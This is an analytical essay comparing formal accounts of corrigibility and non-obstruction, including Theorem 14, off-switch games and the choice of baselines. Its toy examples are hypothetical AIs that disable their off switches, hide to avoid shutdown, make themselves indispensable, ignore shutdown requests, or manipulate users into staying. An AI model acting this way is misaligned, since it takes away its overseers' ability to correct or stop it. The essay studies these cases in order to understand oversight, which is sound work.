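Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every feature missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could trade some of it for more of what the proxy rewards. They also show that the person's loss can be as large as you like if a missing feature can fall far enough and, roughly, the person's utility can't stay above any fixed level as the features become more and more extreme. In the table, the minimum of 0 limits the loss.

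The person does better if they can replace the proxy at regular intervals, based on how the robot has allocated resources so far. In the paper's interactive version, the person benefits even under adversarial assumptions about the robot. Shah summarised the result as a guarantee that a person with the right strategy can gain from a robot that is correctable and slow. If the robot is correctable and something also limits its impact, the person can get as close as they like to the highest possible utility.

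In the example, the designers could wait until all four features were near 5, then switch the proxy to diversity and well-being whenever the robot went too far towards revenue and engagement. If they switched often enough, their utility would stay close to 20.

This strategy would fail with a fast robot. Suppose the robot always maximises the current proxy before the designers can replace it, and each proxy can include only two features. The other two features are then at 0 every time the designers check, so the designers' utility is never above 14.1. They are worse off than at the start, even though the robot accepts every new proxy. This case is the exception Turner had in mind.

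For a slow robot, the result comes close to guaranteeing non-obstruction. Nothing in the model changes without the robot, so a person who ends up better off than at the start is better off than they would have been without the robot. The model also allows many different utility functions, as long as the person wants more of every feature, which excludes someone who wants the system to show less advertising.

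However, the robot cannot block a new proxy or influence the person who chooses it. The model assumes that the robot is correctable and shows what people can gain from this. It therefore supports the claim that corrigibility can be enough under the right conditions, but not that it is necessary. Turner found the paper relevant and suggestive. He wanted to think carefully about what else the guarantee might require, such as an intelligent enough overseer or a restricted set of goals, and Shah agreed.

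### Nayebi's proof that corrigibility and benefit are independent

Aran Nayebi, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that neither corrigibility nor good results guarantees the other. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, he analyses a version of the off-switch game in which the AI, an assistant, also sends the overseer a message before it moves. He proves both directions of the claim in Proposition 2, each with an example.

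The first example is a corrigible assistant that does harm. Its planned action is always worth −2 to the overseer, and not acting is worth −1. The assistant tells the truth, waits for approval and would shut down if asked. But this overseer approves everything, so the assistant acts and the overseer gets −2.

The assistant could have saved the overseer a point by turning itself off. Nayebi's design discourages this because it scores the assistant on deference, keeping the switch working, honesty, low impact and task success, in decreasing order of weight. Weights of 11, 7, 6, 5 and 1 would satisfy the paper's conditions in this example. An assistant that waits and is honest then scores 11 + 6 − 2 = 15. One that turns itself off without being told to scores at most −11 + 6 − 1 = −6.

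In the second example, an incorrigible assistant does good. Its action is worth a small positive amount, say 0.5, and not acting is worth 0. The assistant says nothing, disables the off switch and acts immediately. The overseer gains 0.5 but has no control over the decision.

In the first example, the overseer isn't vigilant, because they approve an action that is worse than shutdown. The assistant also isn't cautious in Carey and Everitt's sense, because shutting it down leaves the overseer below the neutral level of 0. Either problem alone would prevent a benefit. The careless overseer would still get −2 if not acting were worth 0, and a vigilant overseer would stop the action but get −1 if not acting were worth −1.

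With both problems fixed, Nayebi proves in Proposition 3 that an assistant built to his design is beneficial. He first shows that the assistant is obedient, then uses Carey and Everitt's result that shutdown instructability guarantees benefit. Nayebi criticises their approach for relying on an explicit account of the overseer's utility, which his own scoring system is meant to avoid. But his guarantee still depends on vigilance and caution, which both refer to what the overseer really values.

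### Why this doesn't conflict with Theorem 14

The incorrigible assistant might look like a counterexample to Carey and Everitt's Theorem 14, which implies that a disobedient AI must be obstructive. The assistant is disobedient, but its overseer does better than they would under shutdown.

However, the theorem covers every change that preserves vigilance, not just the overseer's actual goal. Suppose the overseer would instead lose 1 from the action and would always ask the AI to stop. They are vigilant, but an AI that ignores requests still acts, so they get −1 instead of the 0 they would get from shutdown. The AI benefits the overseer under one goal and obstructs them under another, as the theorem implies.

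The corrigible assistant doesn't contradict the theorem either. It is obedient, but its overseer isn't vigilant, and the theorem requires both. The table compares the cases, using the overseer's actual goal for the two columns of numbers:

| Case | With the AI | Under shutdown | Beneficial? | Non-obstructive for all changes that preserve vigilance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient AI, careless overseer | −2 | −1 | No | No |
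| Obedient AI, vigilant overseer | −1 | −1 | No | Yes |
| AI that disables its off switch | 0.5 | 0 | Yes | No |

The case of the careless overseer does count against the simpler view that a corrigible AI is always non-obstructive. The assistant is honest and waits for an answer, so Turner's exception for AI systems that act too fast doesn't apply. The overseer still ends up worse off than if the assistant had been shut down.

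The vigilant overseer's case shows that an AI can also be non-obstructive without being beneficial, if shutdown is bad for the overseer. Nayebi's result does not contradict the theorem, but it is a good reason not to treat non-obstruction as a guarantee of good outcomes.

For games with several rounds, Nayebi defines net benefit differently, subtracting what the overseer would get if the AI shut down at the start. The vigilant overseer in the table then has a net benefit of 0, which counts as beneficial. This brings net benefit closer to non-obstruction, because both compare the AI with shutdown. But the new definition still covers only one goal, so the AI that disables its off switch counts as beneficial, with a net benefit of 0.5.

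## Which goals and changes of mind the AI must respect

The set of goals determines whether an AI that disables its off switch counts as non-obstructive. Turner leaves out goals he considers silly, whereas Theorem 14 covers every goal an overseer could have, including the goal of being obeyed, as long as the change to the goal in question preserves vigilance.

Turner's example is the goal that nobody ever activate an AI. Every activated AI obstructs this goal, so including it wouldn't help designers tell a good AI from a bad one. The goal that an AI stop when its overseer asks doesn't have this problem, because an obedient AI satisfies it.

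Turner's mathematics doesn't clearly exclude overseers who care about obedience for its own sake either. A payoff function gives a number to each ending of the game, and in a game tree only one path leads to each ending, so the function could give a higher number to "a forest, and the AI obeyed" than to "a forest, and the AI refused". Turner remarked that payoff functions can draw finer or coarser distinctions than one would like, but thought this unimportant for his purposes. It matters a lot here, because if two endings with the same forest must get the same number, the set can't include any overseer who cares about obedience for its own sake.

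### Turner's counterexamples under the theorem

Suppose the overseer has asked the AI to shut down. The table gives illustrative scores out of 100 for the AI that goes into hiding and the empowering AI that nobody can correct.

| Overseer's goal | AI shuts down | Hidden AI keeps running | Empowering AI keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting a forest | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Using the computers the AI runs on | 20 | 5 | 60 |
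| Achieving things without an AI's help | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Having the AI stop when asked | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Neither AI obstructs the overseer who wants a forest. The hidden AI obstructs someone who needs its computers, unless it returns them and the energy it used. The empowering AI could presumably supply better computers, but it obstructs a mountaineer who wants to reach the summit unaided. Both obstruct the overseer who wants the AI to stop when asked.

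These two AIs harm an overseer only if the overseer values the shutdown itself or something it would bring, which can be quite ordinary. For example, a town's insurer might refuse to let the town reopen a power station until the AI is off. Even if the townspeople have no opinion about obedience, they go longer without the station's electricity each time the AI ignores a request to shut down.

A counterexample to the theorem would have to be a disobedient AI that obstructs nobody. The AI that hands over money and then shuts off was not one when the request came after the gift. It is also not one if the transfer takes a day and the overseer can ask it to stop at noon. If it stops, it is obedient. If it finishes the transfer anyway, it is disobedient, but it might harm someone who would lose their welfare benefits by having too much money.

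### What the set of goals has to contain

For any goal, compare the AI with shutdown in two groups of cases. In the first group, the AI keeps running although the overseer has asked it to stop, or although a vigilant overseer would have asked. Let q be the probability of such a case, and let L be the overseer's average loss compared with shutdown when it happens. Let B be the contribution of all the other cases to the overseer's expected gain over shutdown. The AI obstructs the goal if

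qL > B.

Obedience and vigilance are necessary for a set of goals exactly when every AI that lacks at least one of them obstructs some goal in the set, though not necessarily the same goal for each AI. Each goal must come with a description of how an overseer with that goal would behave, because the overseer's behavior affects how often the AI ignores the overseer.

Suppose the empowering AI is worth 40 points more to the overseer than shutdown, whether or not they ask it to stop, and they lose w points whenever it refuses. An overseer who is certain to ask is obstructed if w is above 40. An overseer who asks one time in ten is obstructed only if w is above 400, because the other nine times they get the AI's help without being refused. Many people might want control over the AI but not value it that highly.

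Carey and Everitt avoid this problem by allowing penalties large enough to outweigh all the good the AI does. But a much simpler overseer is enough for disobedience. This overseer always asks the AI to shut down, and is therefore vigilant. Their utility is 0 if the AI shuts down and −1 if it keeps running. A disobedient AI has some chance of continuing to run, so the overseer's expected utility is below the 0 they would get under shutdown.

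This one overseer is enough to make obedience necessary, because any set that includes them excludes every disobedient AI, however rarely it disobeys and however much it helps everyone else. Like the overseer with the silly goal, whom they closely resemble, they want no AI to be running. But the overseer with the silly goal wishes that nobody had ever started it, which no AI can satisfy, while this one only wants it to stop now. To avoid the theorem's conclusion about obedience, Turner would have to leave out this overseer too, along with anyone sufficiently like them.

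No single goal can ensure that an AI stays vigilant, because its vigilance might lapse at any moment, and a lapse at that moment would have to set the goal back. These goals don't have to mention obedience. For example, a user who sometimes forgets to close the chatbot on a tired evening might be a pilot, who would lose their licence if they flew without enough sleep. The pilot cares only about results. With a varied enough set of such goals, every lapse could set back at least one person's goal.

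### Whether it is reasonable to want obedience

One argument for including goals about obedience is that every command is part of the overseer's control over the AI. In an example from *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, an overseer orders an AI to draw pictures of cats. The AI aims to preserve the overseer's power to correct it, and since the pictures seem unrelated to that power, it might conclude that drawing them doesn't matter. The paper treats this conclusion as foolish, because the overseer's spoken commands are part of that power and ignoring even one takes some of it away. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024), a summary of Harms's proposal, says more generally that a command is usually an attempt to correct a mistake of inaction.

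If this is right, an overseer loses something when the AI disobeys, even if they don't care about the thing they ordered. But the loss may be too small to count as obstruction. Suppose an overseer could attain 20 under shutdown, 60 with an empowering AI that ignores commands, and 65 with one that obeys them. The AI that ignores commands leaves the overseer 5 worse off than the obedient one would, but 40 better off than shutdown would. The argument supports the theorem's conclusion only for overseers who would not give up power over the AI for any amount of power over everything else. Potham and Harms recommend roughly this priority for the AI, but the people it works for may not share it.

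The argument also concerns a wider kind of obedience than the theorem does. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, a discussion with Jeremy Gillen, Harms said that any corrigible AI can be shut down, but that an AI that can be shut down isn't necessarily corrigible, since it might manipulate people, for example. An AI that always shuts down on request but never draws cats could satisfy Theorem 14. Someone who wanted cat pictures wouldn't get any, but they wouldn't have gotten any by shutting the AI down either.

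A more direct reason to include these goals is that people often want control for its own sake. A patient who refuses an operation wants the surgeon to leave them alone, even if the surgeon is right that the operation would help. Carey and Everitt test whether people are in control by asking whether the AI would still obey if those people changed their minds. They add that such obedience could be useful even if designers knew the overseer's utility function and could build an AI to maximise it. An AI that maximised it would serve the overseer's actual goal, but might obstruct other goals the overseer could have had.

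The papers contain arguments and examples but no measurements, so they don't establish how much help people would give up to keep control. The condition qL > B depends on that amount.

By contrast, Turner thinks an event matters to people only if it changes their ability to get what they want. On this view, if someone wants a forest and gets one, it doesn't matter to them that the AI ignored a request along the way. He also observes that every irreversible action makes some goal unattainable but need not impede most meaningful goals. One could similarly argue that each refusal by an AI obstructs some possible overseer, but not one worth worrying about.

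This reply is convincing for the AI in hiding, because its refusal affects only people who want its computers or care about the refusal itself. The reply is less convincing for the empowering AI, which affects almost everything people do. An overseer who tells it to stop may be objecting to the kind of life it has given them, and it would be odd to call that objection silly.

Turner uses a broad set of goals because nobody can state in full what they want. That is also a reason to include obedience in the set, since designers may not know how much people value control. If they leave obedience out and people care about it a great deal, they may build an AI that nobody can stop. If they include it and people don't care, they give up some AIs that would have helped people without obeying them. The first mistake seems worse, mainly because it would be harder to undo.

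### Obeying only some people

An AI could also obey some overseers and refuse others. Turner preferred to think of corrigibility as relative to a set of goals, and imagined an AI that lets people correct it if and only if it knows they aren't trying to maximise torture. He would still call this AI corrigible "to us", and thought people would be fine with it as long as its beliefs were accurate.

That condition is hard to meet. Suppose one overseer in a thousand is a torturer, and the AI recognises 99% of torturers but also mistakes 1% of other people for torturers. Among a million overseers, it would correctly deny control to 990 torturers and wrongly deny it to 9,990 other people, or about ten for every torturer.

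How the AI treats people it is unsure about also matters. Turner's version refuses anyone it doesn't know to be innocent, so an honest overseer who can't prove their innocence has no control over it. An AI that refused only people it knew to be torturers would obey the honest overseer, but also any torturer who hid their intentions well enough.

This problem is unavoidable in Carey and Everitt's model, because a change in the overseer's goal can affect the AI only through what the overseer does. If a torturer and a gardener have the same history and make the same request, the AI has to treat them alike. It can refuse torturers only by refusing whenever it sees certain evidence, such as a suspicious purchase, and a gardener might produce the same evidence by accident. An AI that does this counts as obedient only if there is no chance that its overseer will produce that evidence.

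An AI could avoid most of the difficulty by obeying every request to shut down, whoever makes it, and refusing only harmful orders and modifications. A torturer who shuts the AI down gains nothing they wouldn't have had without it. The danger is that they might order it to help them or modify it so that it will. Such an AI would be obedient in the theorem's sense, and it wouldn't have to decide who deserved to control its off switch. But it couldn't keep fighting a torturer who had told it to shut down, so designers who wanted it to do that would still need it to identify torturers correctly.

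Carey and Everitt think designers need to add constraints that reduce users' control over an AI, because users may make unreasonable or harmful requests. They suggest that control by some democratic process might be better, although a democratic majority could make inappropriate requests too.

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* is more demanding. In one of its examples, an overseer orders the AI to kill a burglar. The AI warns that killing can't be undone and suggests disabling the burglar instead, but obeys when the overseer insists. The paper counts this obedience as correct behaviour for a corrigible AI, and counts refusing to write a Holocaust-denial pamphlet as a failure. Yet it recommends technical limits that would prevent some harmful actions whatever the overseer commands. An AI with such limits would not be completely obedient, though it could still obey every request to shut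 down.

An AI may also have several overseers who disagree. In another of the paper's examples, one overseer wants the AI to mass-produce a new drug and another tells it to refuse. The AI can't obey both, so it chooses the less drastic option and doesn't make the drug. Requests to shut down are easier to handle. If the AI shuts down whenever anyone asks, no request leaves any overseer worse off than a shutdown would, no matter who makes it. But one person can then deprive everyone else of the AI's help.

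### Obeying only in some circumstances

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) limits when an AI must obey a shutdown request. He considers an AI that shuts down on request in certain circumstances, doesn't try to prevent requests in those circumstances, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He takes these circumstances to be the ones in which the AI's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. The AI is free to encourage a shutdown request in them, because that may be the best thing it can do.

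Thorstad questions the claim that such an AI would be hard to build. He doesn't discuss non-obstruction, but his AI is a useful comparison. Nearly every goal would suffer in an existential catastrophe, so this limited obedience protects nearly every goal from the worst possible loss, though not from smaller ones. If a gardener asked the AI to stop cutting down an old apple tree, it could refuse, and the gardener might be worse off than if the AI had shut down.

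The AI also has to recognise when it is in circumstances C, which will be hardest if it has misunderstood what its actions will do. Thorstad replies that people who urgently ask an AI to stop probably have a reason, so the AI should treat the request as evidence of danger and raise its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

A calculation shows how strong this evidence could be. Suppose the AI's plan is worth 1 if it is harmless and −100,000 if it is catastrophic, and the AI puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million. The plan's expected value is about 0.9, so the AI goes ahead. Suppose also that people always give an urgent warning before a catastrophe, but give one in only 1 of every 10,000 harmless cases. After a warning, the chance of catastrophe is about 1% and the plan's expected value is about −1,000, so an AI that cares about the outcome should stop.

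But if the AI thinks people also issue urgent warnings in a fifth of harmless cases, a warning raises its estimate of the chance of catastrophe to only about five in a million. The plan still has an expected value of about 0.5, so the AI ignores the warning. The AI must therefore accurately estimate how often its overseers raise false alarms and agree with them about how bad a catastrophe would be.

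The AI might instead care about the request itself. Thorstad compares this with a dog that wants to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but would rather obey if its owner says to drop it. Thorstad is answering a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which assumes that an AI doesn't care whether it has interfered with its shutdown button, only about what happens afterwards. An AI that cares about human preferences might well violate this assumption once someone has asked it to stop, because interfering with the button would then mean defying that person.

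This approach requires less knowledge, because the AI has to recognise a request and know who is entitled to make it, but doesn't have to judge how dangerous the situation is. However, it must care about requests enough to put them ahead of its task. If it counts an ignored request as a loss of 5 and finishing its task as a gain of 8, it will ignore the request and finish the task.

Thorstad argues that anyone who expects such an AI to resist shutdown has to assume that it would be badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them, even after people had stated them emphatically. He thinks these assumptions need a defence, which is fair to ask of someone who claims that catastrophe is likely. But someone who claims that an AI is non-obstructive has to show that it won't be confused or indifferent when the request comes, and under Theorem 14 even a small chance of either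 would be too much.

### Changes of mind that the theorem leaves out

Theorem 14 leaves out any change that makes a vigilant overseer less vigilant. Carey and Everitt mention an overseer who starts paying less attention to the AI.

Not all inattention has this effect, because vigilance depends on what the overseer observes. Suppose a shopkeeper has an AI that orders stock. Its orders are worth 1 on nine days out of ten and lose 2 on the tenth, while shutting it down is worth 0. The shopkeeper reads a daily report and stops the AI on bad days, for an average of 0.9. If they stop reading the report and let the AI continue every day, the average falls to 0.7. They remain vigilant, because they no longer have any evidence about which days are bad, and 0.7 is still better than shutdown.

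If four days out of ten were bad, letting the AI continue every day would give an average of −0.2. A vigilant shopkeeper who didn't read the report would have to shut the AI down every day. A shopkeeper who let it run without reading the report would be worse off than under shutdown, but this wouldn't count against the AI under the theorem.

An AI could try to prevent such lapses by demanding attention, but this can cause other problems. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, an AI follows its overseer around while they are trying to relax, so that they can notice its flaws. It leaves them alone only after they explain that they need rest to correct it well. In another example, an overseer gets drunk every Friday, which makes them less able to correct the AI. The AI considers secretly giving them a drug that would stop them drinking, but decides that this might shift power from the overseer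 to itself. It instead suggests that they stop drinking, and they refuse.

The overseer is therefore still drunk on Fridays, and might fail to ask for a shutdown they need. The AI could solve this by switching itself off until Saturday, since the overseer doesn't need to ask for a shutdown that has already happened.

The restriction also leaves out some changes of mind that the AI itself is to blame for. Suppose a chatbot sends soothing messages to all its users. One user gains 1 from every conversation, so they have no reason to ask it to stop, and the messages do them no harm. If the user came to dislike the conversations, they would lose 1 from each, but the messages would persuade them to continue. Without the messages, they would close the chatbot and get 0.

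The user was vigilant before the change and isn't vigilant after it, so the theorem doesn't cover the change. As long as the chatbot closes when asked, it satisfies both conditions and counts as non-obstructive for every vigilance-preserving change, even though it would manipulate this user into staying if they ever wanted to leave. The set of changes covered depends on how the AI behaves, so an AI that is good at lulling people has to respect fewer changes.

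Turner's definition is stricter here. His pol(P) includes how an overseer with goal P would respond to soothing messages. If the set of goals includes that of someone who dislikes the conversations, the chatbot obstructs that goal, because the user gets −1 from each conversation when the chatbot is on and 0 when it is off.

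## What the AI is compared with

Turner compares an AI with a world in which nobody ever switched it on. Carey and Everitt instead compare it with a world in which it is shut down when the overseer has the chance to request shutdown, after the AI has made its first decision. Anything the AI did before that moment, good or bad, therefore cancels out in their comparison but counts in Turner's.

### Two AIs that each pass only one test

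Suppose an AI takes over a town's electricity network and lets the manual controls rust. It runs the network worse than the engineers did, so the townspeople's welfare is −5, where 0 is what it would be if nobody had switched the AI on. If the AI shut down now, the lights would go out and their welfare would fall to −10. The AI passes Carey and Everitt's test because the townspeople are better off than they would be if it shut down, but it fails Turner's because they are worse off than if it had never been switched on.

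This AI doesn't have to disobey anyone. It would shut down if the townspeople asked, but they have no reason to ask, since they would lose another 5 if it shut down. It therefore meets both conditions of Theorem 14, obedience and vigilance.

Suppose a robot gardener builds its owner a greenhouse worth 10. The owner asks it to shut down, but it carries on and digs up a flower bed worth 3, so the owner is left with 7. The robot passes Turner's test, because the owner would have had 0 without it, but fails Carey and Everitt's, because the owner would have had 10 if it had stopped.

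| AI | Never switched on | Shuts down | Keeps running | Turner's test | Carey and Everitt's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the electricity network | 0 | −10 | −5 | Fails | Passes |
| Builds a greenhouse, then disobeys | 0 | 10 | 7 | Passes | Fails |

The two tests are related by a simple sum. As before, U is the overseer's utility with the AI, U₀ is their utility under shutdown, and V(P, off) is what they could attain without it. Then

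E[U] − V(P, off) = (E[U] − E[U₀]) + (E[U₀] − V(P, off)).

The first bracket is what the AI adds by continuing, and the second is what it had added or destroyed before the request. Carey and Everitt's test requires that the first bracket not be negative, while Turner's requires that the sum of the two not be negative. The sum is 5 − 10 = −5 for the electricity network and −3 + 10 = 7 for the gardener.

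### How caution deals with the indispensable AI

Carey and Everitt added a condition called caution to stop an AI from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable. An AI is cautious if shutting it down leaves the overseer with an average utility of at least 0, where 0 can stand for whatever level one requires. If 0 stands for V(P, off), the second bracket can't be negative, so a cautious AI that passes their test also passes Turner's for the overseer's actual goal. The AI that runs the electricity network isn't cautious, because shutting it down leaves the town at −10.

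One of the paper's two authors, in a comment on *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, gives the example of an AI that is juggling dynamite and causes a disaster only when it stops. In his work on side effects, Turner similarly asked whether juggling bombs should count as low impact just because the juggler is good at it.

The problem also arises in more ordinary cases. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), discusses what to compare an AI with when penalising it for side effects. In one of her examples, a car accelerates towards a red light while a pedestrian is crossing. Once the car is moving, it will hit the pedestrian unless the AI brakes. The AI has a reason to brake if it is compared with having done nothing since the start, but not if it is compared with doing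 nothing from then on, because the pedestrian would die in that case too.

Carey and Everitt's test has the same weakness as the first of these comparisons. An AI that drives through the light does no worse than one that shuts down at full speed. Caution rules this AI out if shutdown is dangerous enough that its average result is below 0.

Caution applies only to the goal the overseer actually has. Suppose an AI drains a marsh before anyone can object. Shutting it down afterwards may be harmless to an overseer who wants farmland, but an overseer who wants wading birds has already lost them. The AI stops if the second overseer asks it to, so it passes Carey and Everitt's test for both goals, but it fails Turner's test for the goal of having birds. An obedient AI with vigilant overseers would pass Turner's test for a whole set of goals if it were cautious about every goal in the set.

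Carey and Everitt suggest that designers could encourage caution by favouring actions with small or reversible effects, which doesn't require knowing exactly what the overseer values. This would discourage draining the marsh, whoever the overseer was. But caution depends on the average outcome of shutdown, so an AI can count as cautious even if shutdown is occasionally disastrous. For example, if shutdown leaves people 10 units better off nine times out of ten and 50 units worse off the tenth time, they are still 4 units better off on average.

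Whether an AI passes Carey and Everitt's test can depend on how it is shut down. They point out that abruptly switching off an AI in charge of an electricity network could be dangerous, and that it should ideally return control to people responsibly. Suppose the town's AI could spend a week helping engineers repair the manual controls, which would leave the town at −1 instead of −10. Continuing at −5 would then fail their test too, and a vigilant overseer would ask the AI to stop.

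### Applying Turner's test throughout the game

Turner remarks that non-obstruction should hold at every later point of the game, which reduces the disagreement about the gardener. When the owner asks it to shut down, they would get 10 if it were off from then on, but only 7 if it stays on. The gardener therefore obstructs them at that moment, even though they are still glad to have switched it on.

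This assumes that the later comparison is with switching the AI off at that point, which is also how Collman read the condition. Turner's brief remark could instead mean that the overseer must always be able to attain at least as much as they could have without the AI. The gardener still meets the condition on that reading, because 7 is more than 0.

The two tests differ even on the stricter reading. Turner's test allows a very small loss and considers only goals in his chosen set, so a refusal that loses the owner one flower might pass. Theorem 14 allows no loss at all, and it also covers an owner who cares enormously about that flower.

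### What each baseline makes necessary

Under Carey and Everitt's baseline, obedience and vigilance are necessary if the set contains all the goals their theorem covers, but caution is not. To see what changes under Turner's baseline, recall that an AI is worse than shutdown if qL > B, where qL is the expected loss from cases in which it keeps running although the overseer asked it to stop or should have asked, and B is the expected gain from all other cases. Now let G be the good the AI had done before the request, E[U₀] − V(P, off). The AI obstructs the goal by Turner's original test if

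qL > B + G.

The gardener has qL = 3, B = 0 and G = 10, so its refusal would count as obstruction only if qL were more than 10. An AI can therefore offset later disobedience by doing good first. If it began by curing its owner's illness, it could ignore many requests before the owner was worse off than if they had never had the AI. Under the shutdown baseline, the cure would make no difference, because the owner would stay cured even if the AI were shut down.

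But no benefit is large enough for every goal. Carey and Everitt's proof uses overseers who suffer a penalty when the AI keeps running at the wrong time. The penalty doesn't affect what those overseers would get without the AI or after a shutdown, so it leaves G unchanged. A large enough penalty therefore makes any AI that disobeys or lets vigilance lapse obstructive under Turner's baseline as well.

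Under either baseline, the AI must also obey in order not to obstruct the overseer who always asks it to shut down and cares only that it does. This overseer gets 0 without the AI and less than 0 with one that might refuse.

The other half of the theorem fails under Turner's baseline, because obedience and vigilance aren't enough to exclude the AI that runs the electricity network. Suppose the AI runs the network better than the engineers did, and the town gets 5 while it runs but would still be at −10 after a shutdown. The AI passes both tests for people who want to keep it. But if the set of goals includes that of a council that would always order a shutdown, an obedient AI would leave that council at −10, compared with 0 if nobody had ever switched it on. For an overseer like this, non-obstruction in Turner's sense requires caution.

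Turner's baseline also explains why he has to exclude the goal that nobody ever activate an AI. Under the shutdown baseline this goal causes no problem, because somebody has already activated the AI in both of the cases compared. An overseer who cares about nothing else gets the same score whether the AI continues or stops. Carey and Everitt can therefore include this goal in their theorem, along with those of people who hate whatever the AI did first.

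### Imagining a world without the AI

"Never activated" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify what people would do instead. One commenter on Turner's argument imagined an overseer who would reboot the AI and try again if it failed to start. If this always produced an identical AI, any AI would pass the test, however harmful, because it would do exactly as well as its replacement.

A small chance that the overseer would give up doesn't help much. Suppose they want blue walls, and could attain 20 by their own efforts but only 1 with a paperclip maximiser. If the first maximiser failed to start, they would switch on another 999 times out of 1,000. Their expected score without the first one is

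0.001 × 20 + 0.999 × 1 = 1.019.

The maximiser's score of 1 is still below the baseline of 1.019, so it fails the exact test. But it passes if the AI has to preserve only 98% of the baseline, the margin Turner and Collman discussed, because 98% of 1.019 is just under 1.

Turner replied that the comparison needs to be interpreted sensibly. He meant to ask what the designers could achieve if they pursued their goals using their own power, and he didn't think he would be tempted to start another similar AI. This reading restores the overseer's baseline of 20, so the maximiser fails again. It also means the baseline isn't a prediction of what would really happen, since real designers might well start another similar AI.

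Turner noted a related problem. If an unfriendly AI would soon kill everyone anyway, another AI that killed them first wouldn't count as obstructive. His answer was to limit the period considered, and he suggested a year when he introduced the definition and a month in his reply to the commenter. If the unfriendly AI wouldn't arrive within that period, the baseline includes everything people could do in that time, so an AI that immediately kills them counts as obstructive.

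A short period can also give the wrong answer. Suppose people can attain 20 a year on their own. An AI that gives them 25 in the first year and nothing afterwards passes a one-year test, although over ten years it gives them 25 instead of 200.

The one-year limit can also count against an AI that saves its overseers from disaster. Suppose they would score 20 in the first year, but a disaster at the end of it would reduce their score to 0 in every later year. An AI that prevents the disaster uses some of their resources, so they score 18 in the first year and 20 in each later year. The AI fails the one-year test by 2, but over ten years the overseers score 198 instead of 20.

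Repeating the one-year test at every moment could catch the AI that later gives people nothing. Six months in, they would expect 12.5 from it over the next year, so it fails if switching it off would let them attain 20. But this works only if switching the AI off would still prevent the harm. In another of Vika's examples, an AI drops a vase from a tall building. Once the vase is falling, it will break whatever the AI does next. If the fall took more than a year, the test at the start would miss the damage, and later tests would not count it against the AI because switching the AI off would no longer prevent it.

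Even with a time limit, the friendly AI whose activation accidentally sets off a nuclear bomb still counts as obstructive, because the harm is immediate. The shutdown baseline would ignore the explosion, because it happens in both cases being compared, but the AI would probably fail the condition of caution.

The verdict is less strange if we treat the accident as a matter of chance. Turner's attainable utility is an expected value, so if switching on the AI is as likely to prevent an explosion as to cause one, the two possibilities cancel out. If switching it on makes an explosion more likely, designers have a good reason not to do so, however friendly the AI is.

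### When other AIs are already running

When a world already has other AIs, comparing a new one with the world just before it arrived can hide a gradual loss. Turner described a series of AI systems that maximise ad clicks, each making it slightly harder for people to get anything else they want. If 30 such systems each reduced attainable utility by 2% of what the previous one left, together they would reduce it from 100 to about 55.

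Suppose someone then switches on a well-meaning but weak AI that raises it to 56. This AI counts as non-obstructive, yet people are still much worse off than they were originally. Turner thought the baseline was wrong and suggested comparing with an earlier time, such as the early 21st century. But if the baseline is 100, the weak AI fails because of damage that others did, even though it made things better.

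Collman raised a harder case, in which one AI has to protect what another has done. The figures here are illustrative:

1. Designers switch on an AI called X. Its baseline is 20 for every goal, which is what people could attain if nobody ever built a powerful AI.
2. Someone else builds Y, which covers the country in golf courses. X allows this, because golfers would get 95 and everyone else would get 21, all above the baseline.
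3. Y makes the golf courses impossible for people to remove.
4. X could still remove them and give everyone 60. But if X were off from now on, golfers would get 95. Removing the courses would therefore obstruct golfers, so X must either leave them in place or shut down.

Comparing every step with an earlier state of affairs would solve this problem. X could remove the golf courses, because 60 is well above 20. But the same rule would let the gardener ignore its owner, because 7 is above the 0 they started with. Comparing with switching the AI off at each later moment would stop the gardener from doing this, but it would also force X to protect the golf courses. In these remarks, Turner doesn't explain how to get both cases right.

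Carey and Everitt's approach can do so if golfers pay attention. An obedient X could start to remove the courses, but a vigilant golfer would ask it to shut down before they lost anything. X would then stop, leaving them with 95. A golfer who didn't ask wouldn't be vigilant, so the theorem wouldn't require X to protect them. X therefore doesn't have to preserve the golf courses for overseers who never wanted them.

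Collman also doubted that anyone could clearly define a world without powerful AI or anything comparable. Even without AI, people might gradually improve their own biology and connect themselves more closely, until they could reshape the world just as drastically. He thought designers who wanted an AI to beat some moderate level for every goal should say so directly.

A fixed minimum would be easier to state, but someone would have to choose the level, and it could go out of date. Suppose designers require that people be able to attain at least 20 for every goal. If people could later attain 50 by their own efforts, an AI that reduced this to 25 would still pass. A baseline from the early 21st century would have the same problem.

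Turner's answers are good enough for his purpose, which was to explain why people want corrigibility. Most designers can imagine working towards a goal for a month without an AI's help. But the answers aren't precise enough for a proof, because the result can depend on how long the period is and which other AIs the imagined world contains.

Carey and Everitt avoid some, but not all, of these difficulties by starting from the moment of the request. Someone who closes a harmful chatbot might immediately open an identical one, and shutdown would then be no better than continuing. Caution also requires choosing what 0 stands for. If a disaster is coming that an AI did nothing to cause, shutting it down could leave people far below their present standard of living. Whether the AI counts as cautious then depends on whether 0 means life as it is now or life after the disaster.

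## How attentive the overseer must be, and how exact the guarantee is

Turner's pol(P) also differs from Carey and Everitt's theorem in what it assumes about the overseer. It describes whatever an overseer with goal P would do, skilfully or not. The theorem assumes an overseer who always requests shutdown when they should, and an AI that would never ignore the request. Real overseers and AIs are unlikely to meet these requirements perfectly, so it matters how much of the result still holds when they fall slightly short.

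### An AI that is too fast to correct

Turner thought corrigibility generally guarantees non-obstruction, with one exception. An AI might accept every correction and manipulate nobody, yet finish its work before anyone can object.

Suppose a robot gardener tidies a garden two seconds after its owner switches it on. The owner needs ten seconds to see what it is doing and tell it to stop. The robot would stop at once if asked, and the owner can reprogram it whenever they like. But by the time they can react, it has dug up their old roses, which were worth 50 to them. The robot is corrigible in Turner's sense, but it still obstructs the goal of keeping the roses.

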